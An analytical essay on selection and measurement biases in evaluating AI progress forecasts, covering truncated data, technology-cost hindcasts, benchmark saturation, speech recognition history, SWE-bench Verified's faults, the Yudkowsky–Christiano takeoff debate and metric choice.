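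Bostrom's forecast of 2024 for the Go milestone was eight years too late, which became clear within two years of its publication. If another forecast of 2024 is eight years too early, nobody will be able to measure its error until 2032.

Medical statisticians call data of this kind right-truncated. The review *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. The sample's average time from symptoms to death is therefore too short, and it looks shortest for the most recent cases even if the disease has not changed.

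The same thing can happen with how long AI systems take to master a benchmark. A list of mastered benchmarks compiled in October 2026 can include one published at the start of 2025 only if systems mastered it in under two years, but it can include one published in 2015 that took eleven. On a chart of such a list, newer benchmarks would seem to be mastered faster even if the speed of progress had never changed. Progress may have sped up, but the chart would not be good evidence for it.

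Truncation biases a sample more when recent cases make up a larger share of it. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that this happens in the early, exponential phase of an outbreak, when most infections are new and the completed hospital stays are disproportionately short. By the end of an outbreak the overall effect is small, but it can still distort comparisons between earlier and later patients. If researchers publish more AI benchmarks every year, a list of the mastered ones will have the same bias.

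Ending a study at an unusual moment can mislead even when the study covers only one series. Geddes gives the example of Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961. Prices had risen by 33% in 1959, then by only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and Hirschman argued that competing groups would in time see that pushing prices up was futile. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no evidence that the groups had learned this. The two calm years probably reflected the policies of one conservative president. She adds that 1961 may have been the last year with data available, but the problem remains if the latest values are what made the case seem worth explaining. A history of an AI milestone that ends when the milestone is reached also ends at an unusual moment, because the metric has just reached a new high.

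### Technologies that kept getting cheaper

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs are among the most careful tests of trend extrapolation. They include failed forecasts as well as accurate ones, and they don't involve milestones. But the choice of which technologies to study already selects on the outcome.

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a database of technology costs at the Santa Fe Institute, whose compilers had searched the literature and mainly used whatever was available. Removing near-duplicates left 66 technologies. For each one, Farmer and Lafond tested whether costs had fallen over the whole series by more than chance could easily explain. They kept 53 and dropped the 13 that failed the test at the 10% level. Crude oil and nuclear electricity, the only two whose costs rose on average, were among the 13.

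The test also favoured steady improvement over erratic improvement. Milk and corn in the United States both became about 2% cheaper a year, but only milk passed the test. Milk costs moved smoothly while corn costs swung widely, and the milk series was more than twice as long.

To make a hindcast, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive yearly costs, averaged the five changes in the logarithm of cost, and assumed that costs would keep changing at that rate. They repeated this for every possible starting year, producing 6,391 forecasts, and compared these with the real costs up to 20 years later. Long series contributed far more forecasts than short ones. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270, while the sweetener sorbitol, with eight years, accounts for three. They checked that weighting every technology equally did not change the results qualitatively.

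They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The unit is the square of the technology's volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly changes as estimated from the same *m* changes. The second bracket is the same as in the formula for the invented contest, where *m* was 2. The fraction at the front is there because the forecaster now has to estimate the volatility too. For a forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes, the formula gives

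(5 − 1)/(5 − 3) × (10 + 10²/5) = 2 × 30 = 60

The typical error is about 7.7 (the square root of 60) times the volatility. For a volatility of 0.15, roughly that of solar modules, the typical error is 1.16 on the logarithmic scale, which would put the real cost at about three times the forecast or a third of it. With 16 past changes instead of five, the expected squared error falls from 60 to about 19 times the squared volatility.

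The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. The formula treats cost changes in neighbouring years as independent, but they tended to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to their model and chose its strength to match the observed errors. The model then described the errors well for forecasts looking almost any number of years ahead, up to 20. In the longest forecasts, costs fell slightly less than predicted, though Farmer and Lafond had much less data there.

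All these results come from technologies that passed a test nobody could have run at the time of the forecast. Suppose the costs of two technologies both fall by about 10% a year for five years. The first continues to fall at that rate for another 15 years, while the second shows no further trend. A forecaster in the fifth year would have the same evidence about both and make the same forecast. Over the full 20 years, however, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost is −0.10 for the first and −0.025 for the second. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average has a standard error of 0.10/√20, or about 0.022. To pass the test, a technology's average must be at least 1.3 standard errors below zero. The first is about 4.5 below and passes, but the second is only 1.1 below, so the analyst drops it and its failed forecast.

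*Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* describes this mistake in a medical study that would use patients' average weight over the whole follow-up period to classify them as overweight or normal at entry. A patient who lost weight because of undiagnosed heart disease could then count as having had a normal weight from the start. A technology's average rate of improvement over its whole history also depends on what happened after the forecast. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends deciding which patients are eligible using only information that exists when follow-up begins, and the same rule would work for technologies. Farmer and Lafond could have applied their test to the data before each forecast and kept every technology that passed, whatever happened to it later.

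It is hard to tell how much the filter improved Farmer and Lafond's results. The hindcasting rule does not assume that costs fall, so after a run of increases in the cost of nuclear electricity it would have predicted more, and it might have done well. But the filter does tend to remove technologies that got cheaper for a while and then stopped. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They also write that breaks in trends happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. The 53 technologies include some clear breaks, but a break large enough to cancel most of a technology's progress could have excluded that technology, so their conclusion is based on a sample that leaves out some of the worst breaks.

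The choice of data may have had a similar effect before the test. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil shock and don't show its effect on chemical costs.

Farmer and Lafond say they dropped the 13 because they were interested in technologies that are improving. That is a legitimate focus, and they list the excluded technologies with their test results. They also say that their basic results do not depend on which technologies they include. To test this, they drew 26 of the remaining 53 technologies at random, 10,000 times, and found that errors grew with forecast distance in much the same way. This shows that no small group of the 53 was responsible for the result, but not how excluding the 13 affected it, because none of the draws included them.

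*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) predicted costs for 51 products and technologies from cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Its hindcasts took the later production figures as known. This common practice separates errors about costs from errors about production, but a real forecaster would have to predict both.

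Farmer and Lafond's work shows roughly how accurate extrapolation is for technologies that keep improving, but not how likely a technology is to keep improving. The 13 dropped technologies are about 20% of the 66, but that is not an estimate of how often progress stops, because technologies were included in the database based on availability and some of the 13 may never have been improving. The roughly 5% chance they gave of solar modules getting no cheaper by 2030 is limited in the same way, since it assumes that the modules behave like the 53 technologies that passed the test. Anyone in 2013 who thought the modules might stop improving should have given a higher figure, but could not have worked out how much higher from the hindcasts.

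## What happened to the trends that stalled or were abandoned?

Farmer and Lafond could at least list the 13 technologies they dropped. For AI, the best place to look for missing cases is an archive of benchmark results, which includes tests that saw little progress as well as famous ones. But scores in such an archive can stop rising for several reasons. Suppose the winning score in the invented contest reaches 65 out of 200 and stays there. The programs may have stopped improving, the strongest teams may have stopped entering, or the answer key may contain so many mistakes that even a perfect program would score only 65. If the score stopped rising at 198 instead, the likely explanation would be saturation, meaning the test has almost no room left for higher scores.

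These four fates have different consequences for someone who predicted a crossing at 80 points in 2007.

| Fate | What the archive shows | What it means for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stopped | A flat line well below the maximum | Wrong or late |
| Researchers lost interest | Few new results, or none | Unknown, since a good program might have crossed unobserved |
| The test was saturated | A flat line near the maximum | The crossing has probably happened already |
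| The test was faulty | A flat line, or a rise for the wrong reasons | Neither confirmed nor refuted |

### What the archives recover

The largest search of this kind is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which covered 3,765 benchmarks for language processing and computer vision. It used results from Papers With Code, a public archive, to track the best score on each benchmark over time. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The other 1,830 had too few to show much of a trend, let alone when a score crossed a given threshold.

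To compare the shapes of the curves, Ott and colleagues required at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, about 17% of the total. Some of these used several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves. A program that groups curves by shape sorted them into three clusters:

- 460 curves (43%) rose fairly steadily. The example that Ott and colleagues give of this pattern is ImageNet.
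- 378 (35%) rose early and then went nearly flat.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply.

Ott and colleagues note that a curve can go flat because the technology stalled, because researchers lost interest or because the test reached its ceiling. The clustering does not separate these causes, so on this evidence alone, the share of curves on which progress stopped could be anywhere from almost none to the full 35%. The five-entry rule also excludes some of the clearest failures. For example, a benchmark does not qualify if the first two programs set records and the next twenty fail to beat them.

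Gaps in the archive can look like stalls too. To estimate how much was missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. Fourteen of the 365 reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in total. The archive had records from 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. A curve that is flat for two years may therefore be missing a result published during that time.

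Loss of interest is easier to see in the figures on use. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. Ott and colleagues also tried to count abandoned benchmarks, meaning those with no further results from a given year onwards. The count was highest for 2021, the last year they examined, but they warn that the cutoff in their data probably inflated it. A benchmark whose next result came in 2023 would look abandoned in an archive that stops in 2022.

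Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the ceiling, and stagnated if the top systems are indistinguishable for any other reason. By their index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

The index does not keep those two conditions apart, however. It starts from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divides this by the gap's standard error to get *R*, and then computes

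index = exp(−*R*²)

so that a value near 1 means the leaders are tightly bunched. Anything from 0.7 upwards counts as high. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best systems score 90% and 85%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, when they calculate the standard error, because otherwise a few enormous tests would dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about 10 percentage points, *R* is 0.48 and the index is 0.79. If the two systems score 30% and 25% instead, the index is 0.88. The test on which the best system fails 70% of the questions comes out as more saturated than the one on which it fails 10%.

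This happens because the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that tightly bunched low scores reflect stagnation, and that a new kind of model could separate the leaders again. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some on which progress has stopped as well as some that systems have mastered.

The count of 29 also depends on using the square root of the number of questions. If the standard error is calculated from all 400 questions instead, the index for the 90% and 85% scores falls from 0.79 to 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for their 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five, though most moved only to a neighbouring band and the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

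The study by Akhtar and colleagues also provides little evidence about abandoned tests, because it was designed to leave them out. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from AI developers, but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. They also required up-to-date leaderboards, and added benchmarks from widely cited papers and targeted searches. These criteria make sense for a study of tests in current use, but they weaken the comparison by age, in which 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every system passes, so the old benchmarks in the sample are probably less saturated than old benchmarks in general.

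### Speech recognition, 1995 to 2017

Neither archive records why a particular curve flattened. For one trend, the recognition of ordinary telephone conversation, other records explain much of what happened. The usual metric is the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The main test material is Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on a set topic.

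In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) listed the best error rates over time as 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, compared with an estimated 4% for people. These results come from different evaluations, so the series is only a rough guide.

Between the last two dates, many people gave up. Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) declared speech recognition dead and said progress "has clearly halted". According to Fortner, accuracy levelled off at 80% in 2001, far below the 98% people achieved, and larger collections of text and faster computers didn't help. A second assessment, done at Carnegie Mellon University five years later, found the same result. DARPA, the American defence research agency, moved its money elsewhere, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped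 testing conversational speech.

The official history only partly fits this account. Fortner gives 2002 as the last year of the tests, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists conversational telephone speech among the tasks as late as October 2004. From 2005 to 2009 the English tests covered meetings. IBM's 15.2% comes from a 2004 evaluation and is almost five points better than the level at which Fortner thought progress had stopped. The recordings were different, so some of that gain may not be real. Still, the trend seems to have slowed before it lost its regular test. The graph has a gap after 2004 partly because nobody was running the test. Fortner says DARPA left because accuracy had plateaued, so the stall and the loss of interest were not independent.

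Deep neural networks changed the trend again. Saon and colleagues credit a 2011 paper with showing the networks' large advantage, and report that by 2015 several groups could easily reach error rates of 12–14% with much simpler systems than IBM's 2004 entry. In October 2016 a Microsoft team announced an error rate of 5.8% in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). The team had sent the same test recordings to professional transcribers as part of their ordinary work, without telling them the recordings were special, and the transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong.

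Taking 5.9% as the threshold and October 2016 as the crossing, one can work out what a forecaster would have said at different times. From 1995 to 2000 the error rate fell by 23.7 points, or 4.74 a year. At that pace, the remaining 13.4 points would have taken

(19.3 − 5.9) / 4.74 = 2.8 years

which puts the crossing in 2003. The other dates below come from the same four-point history, except for the last row, which takes Fortner's plateau at face value.

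| Results used | What stays constant | Predicted crossing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 and 2000 | Points lost each year | 2003 | 13 years too early |
| 1995 and 2000 | Percentage fall each year | 2007 | 9 years too early |
| 2000 and 2004 | Points lost each year | 2013 | 3 years too early |
| 2000 and 2004 | Percentage fall each year | 2020 | 4 years too late |
| 2001 and 2006, from Fortner | The error rate itself | Never | Missed the crossing |

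Human-level transcription was therefore overdue for most of the period. It would have arrived seven years before Fortner wrote if the linear trend seen in 2000 had continued. Extrapolating the flat trend seen in 2010 suggested that it would never arrive, although it was only six years away. An analyst classifying AI trends in 2010 would have listed this one as stopped, but by 2017 would have
 listed it among those that stay flat and then rise sharply.

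A forecaster in 2000 could not have used the 5.9% figure because nobody had measured it yet. The usual estimate of human performance was 4%, which the Microsoft team traced to a "personal communication" whose source they could not establish. With 4% as the threshold, the last of the calculated dates moves from 2020 to 2026, and Microsoft's 5.8% does not count as a crossing. Even against 5.9%, Microsoft's claimed lead was only 0.1 points, or about 21 of the roughly 21,400 words that Saon and colleagues report for the Switchboard part of the test.

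Others soon disputed Microsoft's claim to have matched people. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), from IBM, reported a lower error rate than Microsoft's, 5.5%, but did not claim parity, because IBM's own measurements suggested that people did considerably better than 5.9%. The test's reference transcripts also contained errors. After correcting them and departing from the official scoring rules, Faria, Janin and colleagues found in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) that even commercial systems could score below 5%. Slow progress, lost interest and faulty transcripts all affected this trend, so classifying it only as stalled or abandoned would be misleading.

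In May 2015, Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and said they believed machines could reach human accuracy within the next decade. They did not publish a calculation, but their figures for 2004 and 2015 imply that machines would reach the paper's human error rate of 4% in 2021 if the error rate fell by the same number of points each year, or in 2027 if it fell by the same percentage. Machines met Microsoft's threshold for human accuracy within 17 months of the forecast, but had not reached 4% by 2017.

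### A record that ended because the test was faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A system gets a description of a fault and has to change the program so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had checked the problems, and developers adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

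OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In most of these, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, so correct solutions failed.

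If no honest solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best system would have been less than three points below that ceiling, though 19 points below a perfect score. The ceiling is rough because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and it did not audit the other 362. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent slowdown was saturation caused by faults in the test.

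Exposure to the answers, by contrast, raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and models are trained on public text. OpenAI used one of its models to test three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT‑5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling release notes that named the required detail.

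A forecaster in February 2026 who extended the recent pace of one point a month would have predicted a score of 90% by November. To reach that score, a system would have to solve 450 problems, including at least 32 of the 82 faulty ones. Neither reaching 90% nor stalling at 83% would show whether the forecaster had been right about coding ability, because a system that scored 90% might have memorized the answers and one stuck at 83% might still be an excellent programmer.

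OpenAI sells models that competed on SWE-bench Verified, so it had a commercial stake in its decision to drop the test. However, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". An archive of scores alone would show a rise, a slowdown and then fewer results from a major developer. A real stall followed by a loss of interest would produce the same pattern.

### Are stalls only temporary?

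Defenders of trend lines can argue that stalled trends are usually only delayed. Progress in conversational speech recognition resumed after a stall, and 241 curves in Ott and colleagues' archive rose after a flat period. New benchmarks also seem to saturate quickly. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, though some of those may have stagnated instead.

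This is a good argument against treating a plateau as permanent, but it does not make forecasts that gave a date more accurate. Suppose one forecaster in 2000 extrapolated the straight line and gave a 90% chance that machines would match professional transcribers by the end of 2005, while another gave 10%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01, and the crossing in 2016 changes neither. The first forecaster was right that it would happen eventually, but anyone who had planned a product or a policy around 2005 would have waited another eleven years. A pessimistic reader of Fortner's essay who gave a 10% chance of a crossing by the end of 2020 would also have scored 0.81, if Microsoft's result counts.

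The overall record also would not improve if every stalled trend recovered. If the 40 trends that never crossed in the earlier example had all crossed ten years late, the forecaster would still have been within two years of the right date for only 40 of the 100.

Short stalls cause smaller forecast errors. A one-year pause makes a forecast wrong by about a year, which is within a two-year margin. But a forecaster in the middle of a plateau has to judge how long it will last, and Ott and colleagues' curves offer little help. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) had risen sharply by the end of the record. Giving every such curve a 39% chance would give an average Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Even this comparison favors the forecaster, because the curves that later rose were mostly flat from the start, while the others went flat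 after an early rise. Some of the other 378 may also have risen since the record ended.

Scoring real forecasts of overdue milestones requires a list of milestones written before anyone knew which would arrive. Speech researchers have kept such a list since 1997. *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2011) describes a survey that asked people at a speech-recognition workshop to put dates on possible future events, and was repeated in 2003 and 2009. When Moore and Marxer (2023) published *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, the survey had run five times. Several statements appeared in more than one round, so readers can see what respondents expected of a milestone even after its first predicted date had passed.

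## How much depends on choosing the metric after the fact?

Most retrospective studies have no list of milestones like the one speech researchers keep, so the analyst chooses what to plot, and on what scale, after the result is known. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about how much this freedom matters. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, with years of visible warning. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come suddenly, and that smooth trends in the past were weak evidence against it.

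The exchange began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published a transcript in November, and the two continued the discussion in the comments and in other chats.

### Can anyone name the smooth line beforehand?

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo had surprised people who expected gradual progress, and that they had later found measures that made it look ordinary. In hindsight, he wrote, "somebody will always be able to draw a straight-line graph", because by then they know which graph to draw. In another chat a week later, published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he used the atomic bomb as an example. It was an enormous jump in destruction per bomb, but he suggested that it might look like business as usual when measured by destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry.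 A forecaster in 1940 who trusted the per-dollar graph would have had no warning that a single aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that finding a smooth measure after the fact is no evidence that forecasters could have used it beforehand. The argument does not establish that progress usually comes in jumps, because an analyst would also find smooth measures if progress were gradual.

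Christiano replied that if several measures might turn out smooth, people could list them now. Someone who believes in gradual progress should give each one a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would, and the results would show who was better calibrated. For example, Yudkowsky might give each of five trends a 20% chance of breaking, while Christiano gave each 5%. If the trends are independent, the chance that none breaks is 0.95⁵, or 77%, on Christiano's figures and 0.8⁵, or 33%, on Yudkowsky's. Five unbroken trends would favour Christiano by 2.4 to 1. If exactly one broke, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1.

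So a belief in gradual progress can be tested, at least for the measures on the list, but the measures easiest to list may not be the ones people care about. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a dispute over perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, had plotted perplexity over time and found that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the earlier trend. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that nobody could have told from that line at which value a model would become useful. Perplexity could fall by one point a year for twenty years with no dangerous ability appearing, and then one could appear the next year.

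Yudkowsky compared this to a shell game, in which gradualists point to a smooth trend in one quantity and then expect smoothness in another. Christiano answered that he was equally willing to forecast revenue, jobs or scores on any current benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose something else if he accepted none of these. There was also some evidence that perplexity tracked things people cared about. In Google's tests of a chatbot, for example, it correlated closely with human ratings of the replies.

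### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky both extrapolated straight lines when predicting the next few years. As Astral Codex Ten put it, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden catastrophe, so the two worlds look the same until then. Yudkowsky also spread his probabilities widely. He said it would be very hard to find an event within five years that he considered 75% likely and Christiano only 25%. He offered some events that he thought Christiano's view made more likely, such as the world economy doubling within four years, but a bet on that could take decades to settle.

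Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about how to measure results that were already public. In November 2021 they discussed EfficientZero, a program whose developers said it had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view. People often said that MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, used 200 million frames, which makes EfficientZero look 2,000 times as efficient. But Branwen guessed that a more economical version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to perform equally well.

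Early in 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally recorded one disagreement. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano started below 4% but raised his estimate after he checked past IMO papers and found that contestants sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems.

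Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems in 2025, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, closed on 9 December, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, so the evidence favours him by 2 to 1, but neither forecast was good. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85.

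The bet did little to settle the argument about smooth metrics. Christiano had written beforehand that it would provide little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The result also depended on the threshold. Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything they had solved. If the bet had been about the hardest problem on the 2025 paper, the same performances would have counted as a failure. Traders also disagreed about how to apply the agreed threshold, arguing over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper. Christiano eventually told them that only a system built before the contest would count.

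### The chance of finding a smooth metric

Yudkowsky's complaint can be put into numbers. Suppose an analyst tries *k* metrics and each has a probability *q* of looking smooth. If the metrics are independent, the chance that none looks smooth is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each metric independently has probability *q* = 0.2 of looking smooth, the chance that at least one of *k* = 10 metrics does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An analyst who may choose among the ten will usually find a smooth one, although any particular metric would probably have looked erratic.

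To see how strongly a smooth metric supports the view that progress is gradual, suppose each metric has a 50% chance of being smooth if progress is gradual and a 20% chance if it is erratic.

| Metrics tried | At least one smooth if progress is gradual | At least one smooth if progress is erratic | Evidence for gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 49% | 1.8 to 1 |
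| 5 | 97% | 67% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 1.1 to 1 |

A smooth metric is fairly good evidence of gradual progress if someone named it beforehand, but almost no evidence if the analyst picked it from ten and reports only that a smooth one exists. The evidence becomes useful again if the analyst reports all ten. Five smooth metrics would then favour gradual progress by about 9 to 1, while two would favour erratic progress by about 7 to 1. Christiano's proposal has this advantage if people count every measure on the list.

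The same freedom helps someone looking for surprises. Even if progress is gradual and each metric has a 50% chance of looking smooth, at least one of the ten will almost certainly show a jump.

The formula overstates the chance of finding a smooth metric when metrics are positively correlated. Two tests with similar questions will often rise and stall together, so the second gives the analyst little extra choice. If the ten metrics fall into five pairs that always agree, the chance of finding a smooth one drops from 89% to 67%. If they fall into two groups of five, it is 36%, and if all ten always agree, it is 20%. But some choices exclude each other. A series that grows in a straight line cannot also be straight on a logarithmic scale. If each scale has a 20% chance of giving a straight line, trying both finds one 40% of the time, compared with 36% for two independent metrics.

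### Five separate choices

"Choosing the metric" covers at least five decisions, and each one affected a result in the cases described so far.

| Choice | Two options | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | EfficientZero's raw frame count, or frames needed for equal performance | 2,000 or 4 times as efficient |
| Scale | ImageNet error rate or its reciprocal | AlexNet worth 3 or 6 years of progress |
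| Resource adjustment | AlphaGo on its full hardware or on one graphics processor | Far above earlier programs or only slightly better |
| Fitting window | Go handicap games up to 2012 or up to 2015 | Even game with a top professional in 2015 or 2020 |
| Threshold | Human speech error rate of 5.9% or 4% | Predicted crossing in 2020 or 2026 |

With two options for each of five choices, an analyst can draw 32 different graphs. If each graph independently had a 5% chance of looking smooth, there would be an 81% chance that at least one did. The real figure is probably lower, because the graphs all describe the same history and so aren't independent.

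The choice of scale is easy to overlook because it leaves the data unchanged. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* that one could exponentiate every rating and compare players by ratio instead of difference. The new ratings would predict the same results. But computer chess ratings, which had risen by about 50 Elo points a year, would grow exponentially on the new scale, by about a third every year.

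Whether this affects a forecast depends on the curve. Suppose a program has risen from 2350 to 2400 in the past year and the threshold is 2800. A straight line through the Elo ratings reaches it in

(2800 − 2400) / 50 = 8 years

On the exponentiated scale, 400 Elo points is a factor of ten, so the program must gain nine times its present value. Last year it gained about a quarter of that value, so a straight-line forecast gives 9 / 0.25, or 36 years. An exponential curve on the same scale would give eight years again. The forecaster has to choose which scale to extrapolate in a straight line, and two data points are not enough to decide.

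Felten defended Elo as the natural scale, partly because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. The United States Chess Federation also spaces its skill classes evenly, 200 Elo points apart. This is a good reason to think nobody picked Elo to make computer progress look linear. A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that the only real information is which player is better, so any number attached to skill is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess but thought error rate was a clear natural measure for image recognition. Yet AI Impacts had reasons to doubt that equal drops in error rate represent equal progress.

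Even a well-established scale can have a maximum that limits how long a trend can continue. CITP gives an estimate of about 3600 for the rating of perfect chess and puts the program AlphaZero at around 3500. At 50 points a year, the linear trend could have continued for only two more years.

### Go on three metrics

Christiano and Yudkowsky applied several of these choices to Go in their September 2021 chat. Christiano first measured strength in stones, which are roughly equal to amateur dan ranks, and used a graph on which Go programs had gained about one stone a year. He estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and that one of those stones came from extra hardware. DeepMind's strongest Go program of 2017, which he called AlphaZero, was about eight stones stronger than that version. After allowing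 for hardware, he put the 2017 program roughly six years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched the past for a "hindsightful metric" that made AlphaGo look predictable, and he asked what the chess graph would look like if it were measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano and colleagues record the reply that the Go graph dated from 2014. Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo. By his estimate, programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the 2017 program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and something more because games between versions of a program tend to exaggerate differences, but his final guess was still about ten years.

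The table applies his figures to both programs, counting a stone as 230 Elo points, as DeepMind did.

| Metric | AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Strongest program of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Dan ranks, at one a year | 0 to 1 year ahead | 7 to 8 years ahead |
| Elo, at 200 points a year | 0.6 to 1.8 years ahead | 11 years ahead |
| Elo, minus the hardware gain | within 0.6 years of the trend | at most 9 years ahead |

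If a discontinuity means being ten or more years ahead, only the unadjusted Elo figure for 2017 qualifies. Part of the difference between the first two rows is an artefact. Christiano used "stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, so one stone a year should be 230 points, not 200. At 230 points a year, the 2017 program would be 9 years ahead instead of 11.

The choice of program matters more than the choice of metric. All three metrics put the version that beat Fan Hui close to the trend and the 2017 program well ahead of it. Progress can therefore look on schedule to someone asking when machines beat professionals, but ahead of schedule to someone asking how strong they became soon afterwards.

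The graph's date resolves only part of Yudkowsky's worry, because it fixes the earlier trend but Christiano chose the conversion and the hardware deduction after AlphaGo had won. He was estimating in a chat and asked people who knew more to correct him. The changes between his first figure and his last are a fair indication of how much the estimate can vary with these choices, even when someone is trying to be accurate.

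### Sudden abilities and gradual scores

Language models let researchers study the choice of metric experimentally. In 2022 several researchers described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring metric.

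Suppose a correct answer is ten symbols long, a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten symbols are right, which happens with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average number of wrong symbols | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
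| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

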